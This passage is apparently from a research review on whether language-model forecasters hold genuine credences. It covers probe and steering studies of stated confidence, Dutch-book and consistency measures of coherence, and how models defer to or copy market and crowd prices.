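This suggests that the model's answer and confidence level are largely fixed before it starts to reason. The confidence level may reflect a judgment about the particular question, or a tendency to give certain kinds of question a certain level of confidence.

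Reasoning can still affect individual runs. Smolin and Wilder had two other models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. The Eternis-Forecaster comparison averaged ten runs per question, so it could not show such an effect. Stronger models may also benefit more from reasoning, as the bots in Metaculus's spring season did.

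### Whether the probe has found a credence

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". On this view, Eternis-Forecaster has a credence of about 70% when it states 93%.

But a probe can extract information that the model does not use as a probability. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, compared with 26% to 33% when they did not. A probe could learn to predict the model's accuracy by recognising articles that point clearly to one answer, even if the model never estimates its own chance of being right.

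Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a probe trained to detect truth may instead detect something that happens to coincide with truth in the training data. In earlier work, they tested probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

The probes also differ from most tournament forecasts because they predict whether the answer a model chose is correct. A forecast of 10% on a yes-or-no question is not an answer that can be right or wrong in this sense.

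Choosing an answer can also cause overconfidence by itself. If a model makes rough estimates for five courts and names the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated. This effect doesn't arise in yes-or-no questions, because the organisers choose the event. Eternis-Forecaster may therefore still hedge on yes-or-no questions, even though it is overconfident about its own answers.

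There is also some evidence that strong models act on the probabilities they state. Smolin and Wilder told models to act only if an event's probability was above a threshold between 5% and 33%. They estimated the point at which each model started to act, on a scale tied to its stated probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, started to act close to the instructed thresholds. If its hidden credences were very different from its stated probabilities, it should have started elsewhere.

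### What causal tests add

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Sarfati and colleagues changed only the prompt, but other researchers have changed activations in experiments on factual questions.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had the model Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in answers to trivia questions. They steered the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations. Steering at the token just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, but steering one token later had no effect. They also copied the activations at the token just after the answer from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

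At that token, the model had not yet reached the request for a rating, so its stated confidence came at least partly from a state it had formed along with the answer. This is good evidence against the view that a model only makes up a plausible number when asked for one.

Steering can also change a model's choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), Gemma could answer a multiple-choice question or abstain. It abstained 66.5% of the time when steered toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. However, the researchers built the steering pattern by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with cases where that preference was weaker. The pattern may therefore have included a tendency to abstain as well as a level of confidence.

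A third experiment makes it harder to treat a probe's estimate as the model's credence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Two probes read Gemma 4's activations just after it answered. One predicted whether the model would later stand by the answer or abstain, with a discrimination of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with a discrimination of 0.66. They used almost unrelated activation patterns. Steering along a pattern specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

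A probe trained on correctness may therefore miss the state that underlies the model's stated confidence and guides its choices. A credence guides choices and can be inaccurate, so Gemma's stated confidence may be closer to its credence than a better-calibrated probe estimate is. But the state underlying that confidence may be a willingness to stand by an answer rather than a degree of belief.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives some support to the view that models hold information their stated probabilities don't reflect. The study trained models to state a probe's estimate as their confidence. This produced better calibration than training them on how often their sampled answers were correct, even though those frequencies were a better guide to accuracy. The probe's estimate may have been easier to learn because the models' activations already contained it in a usable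 form. The support is limited because a model can learn to report a number that was not its credence before training.

None of these steering experiments used forecasts. Researchers could take the pattern that a probe finds in a forecasting model and steer the model along it on yes-or-no questions while keeping the articles the same. They could then check whether the stated probability and the price the model will pay for a bet change together, and compare the results with steering along a random pattern. If the pattern represents the probability of the event, strengthening it should raise both a 20% forecast and an 80% forecast. If it represents confidence in being right, strengthening it should lower the 20% forecast toward 0% and raise the 80% forecast toward 100%.

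## Coherence between forecasts of related events

In its first bot tournament, Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies on September 29, 2024 would be above $1.5 trillion, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would be between the two. The first probability should equal the sum of the other two. On sets of questions like this, the Pros' median forecasts for the two parts added up to 1.02 times their forecast for the whole. For the bot team, the ratio was 1.24, and most individual bots did considerably worse.

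Metaculus also split some multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no questions that season, and bots' probabilities for the options often totalled more than 150%. Phil Godzin, who built the next season's best bot, suspected that much of its success came from having a language model group related questions and forecast them together. Metaculus then began asking multiple-choice and numerical questions directly, in formats that force the probabilities to total 100%. Later tournament results are therefore weaker evidence about whether a bot's forecasts would be coherent without that constraint, and most of the evidence comes from experiments.

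### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example of incoherent credences. Someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation, and will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost $1.02 together and always pay $1, so they form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

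Probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. De Finetti proved that they are coherent exactly when no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. If all the probabilities come from one distribution, every bet has an average payoff of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can lose in every outcome. Conversely, any incoherent set of probabilities allows a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, however complicated the events are.

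Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example in which *z* is a share's return on the next trading day divided by the standard deviation of its recent daily returns. In separate sessions, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that *z* would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low.

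Someone betting against the model can buy the two parts and sell the whole, with a stake of one third on each:

| Bet | Cash now | Payoff if *z* is from −1 to 0 | Payoff if *z* is from 0 to 1 | Payoff otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "−1 to 0" | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy "0 to 1" | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sell "−1 to 1" | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

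The payoffs cancel in every outcome, so the bettor keeps 0.0111, a third of the gap. Andrews and Sarkar use the largest profit of this kind as their measure of incoherence:

Guaranteed profit = max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

Here p_i is the stated probability of event i, b_i is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The same number also measures the distance to coherence. To make the three forecasts coherent, at least one has to change by 0.0111 or more, and changing each by that amount is enough, since 0.4111 + 0.3944 = 0.8056, allowing for rounding.

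Dutch book arguments are an awkward way to reason about beliefs, because they assume that people will bet on what they believe. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Christensen (2001) objects that this ties belief to preference, when it is unclear whether preferences bear on what it is rational to believe. The objection is stronger for language models because they have no money to lose.

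Another argument for coherence uses only the Brier score. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, its squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever happens. With 50% on each, they would add up to 0.50. Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that for any incoherent set of forecasts, the nearest coherent set has a better total Brier score in every possible outcome. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends this result.

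### Consistency checks on forecasting questions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr showed in 2023 that GPT-4 contradicted itself on short forecasting questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed a general method of testing for such contradictions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions from forecasting platforms and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and asked models each question separately. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on the forecasts against a market maker whose losses grow quickly near 0 and 100%. For an event and its opposite, forecasts of 50% and 60% miss the correct total of 100% by 10 points, as do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the second pair counts as almost six times more inconsistent.

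A model fails a check if its inconsistency is at least as large as that of the first pair, whose total is 110%. The table shows five of the ten checks. In each of the last two columns, the first figure is for platform questions and the second is for questions from news articles.

| Check | Requirement | Failures by OpenAI's o1-mini | Correlation of inconsistency with Brier score, across models |
|---|---|---|---|
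| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same answer | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

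The investor waiting for a jobs report passes the last check. She gave a weak report a probability of 0.4 and a strong one 0.6. Her credence in a rate cut would be 0.5 after a weak report and one in six after a strong one. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probability of each report, is 0.3, which was her credence before the report.

Many of o1-mini's failures could be due to variation between runs. If each answer has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the total for an event and its opposite will differ from 100% by more than ten points about 48% of the time. The model also failed the paraphrase check about as often as the negation check, which suggests that negation was not especially difficult for it.

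Paleka and colleagues found that inconsistency, averaged over all ten checks, had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.85 with the Brier score, depending on the questions and on which of two measures they used. They hoped such checks could replace accuracy scores on questions that will not resolve for years. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55. Part of the link between consistency and accuracy is that better models do better at both.

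Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them consistent. A program prompted the model with related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

### The same evidence in separate sessions

Andrews and Sarkar ruled out one possible explanation for contradictions, that different sessions find different news. For each of 100 pairs of a share and a date, they gave the model the previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a new session. They collected 365,100 answers across 15 models and all variations of the experiment.

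The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Brier scores could not differ much, because nobody can predict the next day's return well. If *z* followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who used that curve for every share would score about 0.205. Some large contradictions also barely change the Brier score, since an error of 20 percentage points on one of the 14 events adds only about 0.003 to the average. The coherence test can therefore separate models with nearly the same Brier scores.

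GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions had more logical links. Andrews and Sarkar asked it about two shares, including whether both would fall sharply. Adding events can never lower the guaranteed profit, so they also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how tightly they were linked. The guaranteed profit was higher for the tightly linked sets, by about 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days.

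Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, raising incoherence about tenfold in the worst cases. In one, the person asking for the forecast added that their gut feeling was around 70%, and in another, that they were feeling really optimistic. Even mentioning a phone battery at 70% made the forecasts less coherent. A likely reason is that the model moved towards 70% for both an event and its opposite, which would push their total above 100%.

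Little of this model's incoherence was random, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. But the incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one session, perhaps because the model estimated the probabilities of the four ranges first and then added them up.

### Training forecasts to agree

Yuan and colleagues tried to make their web-searching GPT-5.1 forecaster coherent on ForecastBench questions without making it less accurate. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The forecaster answered every question separately. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as a supervisor that read all the answers and the reasoning behind them and revised each forecast. The training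 rewarded accuracy and coherence and penalized large revisions.

The supervisor improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375, and reduced the three kinds of contradiction by 82% to 90%. The table compares it with simpler methods and with versions of it that each lack one part. "Totals" covers opposites and sets of alternatives, and "order" covers the chains.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors in totals | Change in errors in order |
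|---|---|---|---|
| Trained supervisor | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent numbers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the numbers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Supervisor trained without a reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Supervisor without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

Coherence contributed little to the gain in accuracy. The supervisor was just as accurate without a reward for coherence, and it lost most of its advantage when it could not read the reasoning. Its 2.7-point lead over averaging ten runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

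Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones improved the score by only 2.8%, although the theorem guarantees an improvement. The guarantee covers the total score on all the related questions, while Yuan and colleagues scored only the original ones. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, changing both to 50% improves the total score but, if the event happens, worsens the score on that event.

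Noise accounted for only part of the incoherence. If independent random variation had been the only cause, averaging ten runs would have removed 90% of the squared error, but it removed 76% for opposites and 21% for sets of alternatives. Extrapolation suggests that even with unlimited runs, the totals for opposites would typically miss 100% by about eight percentage points, and the totals for alternatives by about 41. Lowering every forecast by the same proportion reduced the error for alternatives by 20%, so the totals were probably too high, as they were for the bots of 2024.

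### How much incoherence counts against credences

It is easy to produce coherent probabilities that don't match any internal state of the model. A program can adjust the model's forecasts afterwards to make them coherent, and a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is also perfectly coherent. Dragonevskiy trained a small model to avoid Dutch books without also rewarding calibration, and two of the four training runs failed. Some of the resulting models gave 50% to everything, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but no longer matched the facts.

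A model that gives incoherent forecasts may still have credences. Psychologists have documented many incoherent probability judgments in people, yet few philosophers conclude that people have no degrees of belief. Accurate statistical models can be incoherent too. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's prediction matches the average of the predictions it would make after seeing new data, with the average taken over the data the model itself predicts. Every approximate model they studied failed in some cases, but how much harm this did depended mainly on the model's accuracy. They conclude that incoherence can signal a problem with a model but does not prove one.

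It is also not quite fair to compare the Pros' better totals with the models', because a person who answers three questions about cryptocurrencies can remember the first answer when giving the third, while a model in a new session cannot. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, therefore distinguish two claims. Questions in separate chats test whether one probability distribution could produce all of a model's answers, while questions in a single chat test the weaker claim that the model is coherent within one conversation. If a model forms its credences anew in each conversation, only incoherence within a conversation counts directly against those credences.

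The lack of memory is only a partial excuse, because a person with a settled opinion can repeat it without remembering the last time they gave it. Dragonevskiy shows why a pure imitator would lack such stability. Suppose half the authors in the training data accept a claim and half reject it, and those who accept it write 80% of the formal texts but only 20% of the informal ones. A perfect imitator would give the claim 80% when asked formally and 20% when asked informally. Both answers are correct as predictions of what an author using that style would write, but the style of the question is no evidence about whether the claim is true. Contradictions caused by irrelevant wording are therefore more damaging than arithmetic mistakes.

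The guaranteed profit helps in judging how much incoherence is too much, because at least one stated probability must be that far from any coherent set of credences. For GPT-OSS-120B without the irrelevant remarks, the distance averages a fifth of a percentage point, which is too small to matter. For Mistral Small 3.2 it averages 20 points, on simple questions with identical evidence. Mistral's numbers might still express badly incoherent credences, but nobody could use one of them to predict what probability the model would give a closely related event, or presumably how it would act on that event.

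When a model's single answers vary by ten points, a total of 110% for an event and its opposite may just be noise. A gap that remains after averaging many runs with the same evidence is more serious, and a remaining gap of ten points or more per forecast would be a good reason to stop treating the percentages as credences. GPT-5.1's persistent error on sets of alternatives may be close to that level, since it totals 41 points across three or more outcomes, or up to about 14 points each. But its searches could have contributed to the error. A search about one candidate tends to find news about that candidate, so each forecast may have been reasonable given what the model had read.

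## Crowd and market forecasts shown to the model: deference or copying

A market price sums up what traders know, so a forecaster who sees one should use it. ForecastBench's tournament entrants receive the price with each market question, and many bots can find prices by searching. A model that submits the price, or something close to it, may have judged that it has little to add, or may simply have copied a number from the prompt.

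### How much weight a price deserves

A rational forecaster starts from the market price *m* and adds only the evidence that the traders lack. In log-odds, the forecast *p* should be

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ln(*m* / (1 − *m*)) + ln(P(E | yes) / P(E | no))

Here E is the evidence the traders lack. The last term compares the probability of E if the event will happen with its probability if the event will not. The formula assumes that, given the outcome, E is independent of what the traders know.

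Suppose a market gives an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that two airlines will complete a merger this year. A model starts from even odds. A regulator approved the merger three weeks ago, which triples the odds, and a court dismissed a lawsuit against it this morning, which doubles them. Without the market price, the model should forecast 86%, from odds of 6 to 1. With the price, it should adjust the market's odds only for the court's decision, because traders have had three weeks to react to the approval. That gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%.

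Copying the price would give 80%, and averaging it with the model's own 86% would give 83%. Multiplying the market's odds by the model's would count the approval twice and give 24 to 1, or 96%. But if the price were a month old, 96% would be correct, since the traders would not have known about the approval.

The price should also get less weight in a thin market, where it may reflect one person's guess, and it matters less to someone with strong private evidence. A lawyer who has seen documents that multiply the odds by 100 should say 99.8% if the price is 80% and 98.5% if it is 40%. A model with no news at all usually has nothing to add to the price and should submit it almost unchanged.

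### Telling deference from copying

Researchers cannot tell from one forecast whether a model deferred to the market price for good reason or copied it, but they can find out by changing what the model sees.

| Change | A model that copies | A model that defers for good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the price with a false one | Follows it all the way | Follows it less if it has strong evidence of its own |
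| Describe the same price as a month old, or as the work of two traders | Gives the same forecast | Moves towards the forecast it would give without the price |
| Add important news from after the date of the price | Gives the same forecast | Moves by as much as the news is worth |
| Ask for written reasons | Repeats the price | Considers what the traders may have missed |

Following a false price is not a mistake in itself, because the model cannot know the price is false. A more informative experiment would tell the model that the number is random and should therefore be ignored. Andrews and Sarkar came close to this when they mentioned a phone battery at 70%, which is no evidence about share prices. If that remark moved GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts towards 70%, as seems likely, then part of the effect of a number in the prompt is unrelated to its value as evidence.

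Written reasons are the weakest of these tests, since a model can change its forecast without changing its reasoning, as Sarfati and colleagues found, but they can still be informative. The superforecasters on ForecastBench saw prices for all 90 of their market questions, and Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The forecast alone would look like a copy, but the sentence suggests that the forecaster had considered whether the price was right.

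### The same models with and without the price

The ForecastBench organisers run their own models twice on the same market questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. A writer who goes by Dominus compared 2,916 of these matched pairs in an analysis posted on August 21, 2026, apparently on the Effective Altruism Forum. Without the price, the median score on the Brier Index was 51.5, hardly better than the 50 a model would get by always answering 50%. With the price, the median was 68.1, and the price helped in 29 of the 30 sets of forecasts.

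As of August 11, 2026, a model that submitted the ten-day-old price in its prompt unchanged would have scored 70.93. Dominus calls this score the copier line, and it moves as new questions resolve. It corresponds to a Brier score of 0.0845, which is Dominus's estimate for that price.

The models therefore did worse than if they had copied the market price. An index of 68.1 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.102, so departing from the price worsened their score by roughly 0.017. Adding random errors of about 13 percentage points to the price would have worsened it by the same amount. Because these models had little or no recent news, they should have stayed very close to the price, and their main fault on these questions was deferring to it too little.

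Of 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the copier line. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it and Cassi AI's system 5.67 points above. Dominus also tested 527 entries separately and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. The test used the market price on the due date, which nobody had seen, although the post describes these entrants as losing to the price they were shown. An entrant who copied the price they were shown exactly could therefore be among the 442.

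Alur and colleagues backtested their AIA Forecaster on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, varying its access to market prices and news. When they withheld the prices, they also blocked the main prediction-market websites.

| What the model had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price only | 0.103 |
| Search only | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |
| Price submitted unchanged, without a model | 0.096 |

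Given only the price, the model again did worse than the price itself. When it could also search, it did clearly better, which it could not have done by copying the price. We would expect this if the model used the price as evidence and combined it with what it found in the news, though 76 questions is a small sample.

### What a correlation of 0.994 shows

The best-known evidence of copying comes from Bastani and colleagues, who reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 points of the price. At the time it was the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues called copying the price a shortcut that reveals little about a model's abilities.

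Good Judgment repeated the figure in July 2026 and complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems were still doing this. The complaint is fair about the leaderboard, because a high score from a copied price is no evidence of forecasting skill. But GPT-4.5 had no access to news, so a perfectly rational forecaster in its position would also have submitted something close to the price. The correlation therefore cannot show whether the model copied blindly or deferred sensibly. A better test would have been to give it an important article published after the date of the price.

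Forecasts can also differ from market prices despite a high correlation. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, forecasts with a correlation of 0.994 can differ from them by about four points. For GPT-4.5, the median gap of half a point is stronger evidence than the correlation that its forecasts were close to the prices.

Some of the anonymous systems near the top of the leaderboard also stay close to the market. Dominus found that 67% of one system's forecasts were within half a point of a market price, and 58% of another's. Half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, so two good independent forecasters would often agree on those questions. Forecasters who read the same news should also agree more closely. But when Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,750 open markets without showing it the prices, its forecasts typically differed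 from the prices by 30 points without search and 23 points with it. Those gaps are much larger than half a point, so the closest systems on ForecastBench probably use market prices, either from the prompt or from a search.

An AI system can rely on market prices without always copying them. In the *Financial Times* backtest on US interest rate decisions, the system wrote in its explanation for April 2026 that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that it could not yet identify where the market was wrong. Good Judgment argues that such a system has to change its forecast whenever the market moves. By contrast, it says, its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 and futures markets swung sharply, and the superforecasters proved right. But the AI was for a time less confident than the market before the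 September 2025 rate cut, so it did not simply follow the price.

### Information beyond the price

Subtracting the market's Brier score from each entrant's does not show which entrants have information that the traders lack. If all entrants answer the same questions, the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) illustrates the problem using ForecastBench's first round, in which all 130 model configurations did worse than the market and 14 of the best 15 had the market price in their prompts.

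Their alternative is to ask how much a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the price. They fit one logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the log-odds of the price, and another that uses the log-odds of both the price and the forecast. Let *a_i* be the probability that the price-only regression gives to what happened on question *i*, and *b_i* the probability from the regression with both. The information gain over *N* questions is

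Gain = (1/*N*) Σ (ln *b_i* − ln *a_i*)

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm equivalent of a bit. A gain of 0.09 nats is like raising the probability of what happened from 60% to 65.6%, and a gain of 0.001 nats is like raising it to 60.06%. A forecaster who copies the price gains nothing. Hedging by pulling every price towards 50% by a fixed factor in log-odds also gains nothing, because the regression can undo it.

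Adding a useless forecast to the regression improves the fit by chance, by about 1/(2*N*) nats on average, where *N* is the number of questions answered. Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount, which is 0.002 nats for a model that answered 250 questions and 0.018 for a person who answered 28.

After this correction, the models in 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026 added about 0.001 nats on average, and newer models added no more than older ones. The 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round added about 0.09 nats. On the same 56 questions, the gap between the two groups was 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. Only one round includes human forecasts, so the size of the human advantage is very uncertain.

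Some of that advantage may come from timing. The superforecasters could read ten days of news published after ForecastBench recorded the price. Vaticinus Research found that the superforecasters' median beat the market by 0.044 in Brier score. Dominus used the price on the due date, with 57 questions from the same round, and found a lead of only 0.017. The two analyses may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that within days the market price reflected much of what the superforecasters knew.

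The models in this analysis were mostly the organisers' standard ones, some with news articles in the prompt. Outside teams' systems that do their own research did slightly better, at 0.004 nats, but almost all of that disappeared when Vaticinus Research left out the best round. The near-zero average is therefore good evidence about models that rely mostly on their training data, but weak evidence about the best bots.

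The researchers disclose that they build forecasting systems. Vaticinus promotes its own prediction engine on the same website where it cites the paper. Such a company benefits from a finding that ordinary models add little, although the data are public and others can check the result.

### Why a weaker forecast can still help

Alur and colleagues found that their system did have information beyond the price. They tested it on 1,610 questions from 322 heavily traded markets, and looked for the weight *w* that gave the best Brier score for a simple mixture:

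forecast = *w* × model + (1 − *w*) × market

The best weight on the model was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. The model alone scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but the mixture scored 0.106.

A mixture of the model's and the market's forecasts can score better than either one because some of their errors cancel, as with repeated runs. The gain over the weighted average of the two scores is *w*(1 − *w*) times the mean squared difference between the forecasts. The published scores imply that the model and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. This is a large difference, and enough of it was in the right direction for the mixture to score better than the market.

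This was a backtest, so a leaked article could have looked like information the traders had missed. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained a leak. When they set the forecast to 50% on every ForecastBench question with several suspected leaks, the Brier score worsened by 0.0007. The mixture's lead over the market was more than six times as large, so leaks probably do not explain the whole lead.

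On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, the best weight on the model's forecast was 0.87, and mixing in the market price did not help. The system's score in that test, 0.075, matches that of the version that had already seen the price. This suggests that the system had already used most of the useful information in the price, although the interval for the weight runs from 0.42 to 1.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied the same problem with weaker models. They had four open models, the largest being GPT-OSS-120B, answer 4,974 resolved questions without search. They compared each answer with an outside forecast, which was a market price, a crowd forecast or, for some questions about economic and other data, a statistical model's prediction.

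For a single model, the best weight depends on two quantities. Let *d* be the model's forecast minus the outside one, and *e* the outside forecast minus the outcome. Then

best weight = −E[*d* × *e*] / E[*d*²]

Suppose that when a model's forecast is 20 percentage points below the market price, events happen four points less often than the price implies. The best forecast then moves four of those 20 points from the price towards the model's forecast, giving the model a weight of 0.2. If the market's errors are unrelated to its disagreement with the model, the best weight is zero, however large the disagreement.

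The best of the four models had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for the outside forecasts after recalibration. Combining the four models' forecasts with the outside ones still improved on the outside forecasts alone by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. The questions had all resolved before the models answered them, so the models' training data may have contained hints despite a 31-day safety margin.

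These results conflict with the Vaticinus estimate less than they seem to. Tiwari and colleagues found a Brier score improvement of only 0.0004 on Polymarket, and the true improvement could be zero. The improvement was about ten times as large on Manifold, where people trade with play money, and larger still on the crowd platform INFER. Vaticinus Research combined all these sources and described the prices as liquid.

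### When deference is right

Under the norm, models should have more to add when fewer people have contributed to the crowd forecast. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by sorting 4,454 market and crowd questions into four groups by trading activity or number of forecasters.

| Participation | Combined weight on the four models | Brier gain from a simpler mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
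| Second quarter | 0.15 | 0.0013 |
| Third quarter | 0.08 | 0.0007 |
| Highest quarter | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

The pattern remained after controlling for the source of the question, the time left and how extreme the price was. Participation was not assigned at random, so busy markets may differ in other ways, such as covering better-reported events.

How well models forecast without seeing the market price also depends on when they forecast. When Lee and colleagues hid the price from ten models in TimeSeek, four did better than the market just after it opened, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill of +0.17. Just before closing, all ten did much worse, and Claude's skill was −0.83. Traders had usually had weeks or months by then to find any information the models could find.

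The models also did best when the price was near 50%. Seven of the ten beat prices between 40% and 60%. When Claude disagreed with a price in that range by more than 20 points, it was closer to the outcome in 81% of 68 cases. If those prices had been right, Claude would have been closer only about half the time.

In the 81 cases where Claude disagreed this strongly with a price below 10% or above 90%, the price was usually closer. Claude could be closer only if the unlikely outcome occurred. The prices gave that outcome a chance of less than 10%, and it occurred about 20% of the time, so Claude's disagreement contained some information, but its forecasts moved much too far from the price. Lee and colleagues suggest that a system should learn when to defer to the market completely, but in these cases giving the model a small weight would probably have done better than either forecast alone.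 The evidence is thin, since the 81 cases can include several forecasts on the same market and the study gives no confidence intervals.

### What models do with a crowd forecast

Tiwari and colleagues also showed the models the outside forecast and asked them the same questions again. The average gap between the models' forecasts and the outside one fell from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points, and the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.84. The models became more accurate, but the improvement from combining their forecasts with the outside one fell by 53%.

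An ideal forecaster would add what it knew to the outside forecast and lose none of its own information, while a pure copier would keep only the outside forecast. The models were about halfway between the two.

The models also updated inefficiently. On average, they moved 43% of the way to the outside forecast. If every forecast had moved by that proportion, the Brier score would have improved by at least 0.011, because a weighted average of two forecasts never scores worse than the weighted average of their scores. It improved by only 0.004, from 0.102 to 0.098. The models apparently moved too little on the questions where moving would have helped most.

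Older models had the same weakness. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast on questions from a live Metaculus tournament. Seeing it made the models 17% to 28% more accurate. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than showing the models the human forecast, even though an average gives the crowd the same weight on every question. A model that could judge when the crowd was likely to be wrong should have been able to do better than the average.

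Instructions can improve a model's use of the market price. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, asked GPT-5.1 about 856 Kalshi markets on whether a company would say a particular word during its next earnings call. They gave the model news and the transcript of the previous call. They included the price as just another item in one version of the prompt, and in another they told the model to start from the price and revise it based on the text.

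| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with news and transcript, no price | 0.199 |
| Model with the price added as another item | 0.167 |
| Model told to start from the price | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% model told to start from the price | 0.139 |

The instruction closed about three-quarters of the gap between the model and the market price, but the model still did worse. It erred mostly by disagreeing with confident traders. When the price was above 70% and the model's forecast was below 50%, the price was closer to the outcome in 13 of 14 cases. When the price was between 50% and 60%, the model was closer in 17 of 30 such disagreements.

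The mixture's lead over the market was only 0.001, and Kim and colleagues, some of whom work for Kalshi or the company LinqAlpha, do not report whether it was statistically significant. The effect of the instruction is much larger and more relevant to credences. It made the model's forecasts much more accurate, although the model's evidence, the price and the articles, was the same in both versions. The plain prompt may have left it unclear whether the researchers wanted an independent forecast, and a person could have misread it in the same way. If that does not explain the difference, the model had no settled view of how much to rely on the price until the instruction supplied one.

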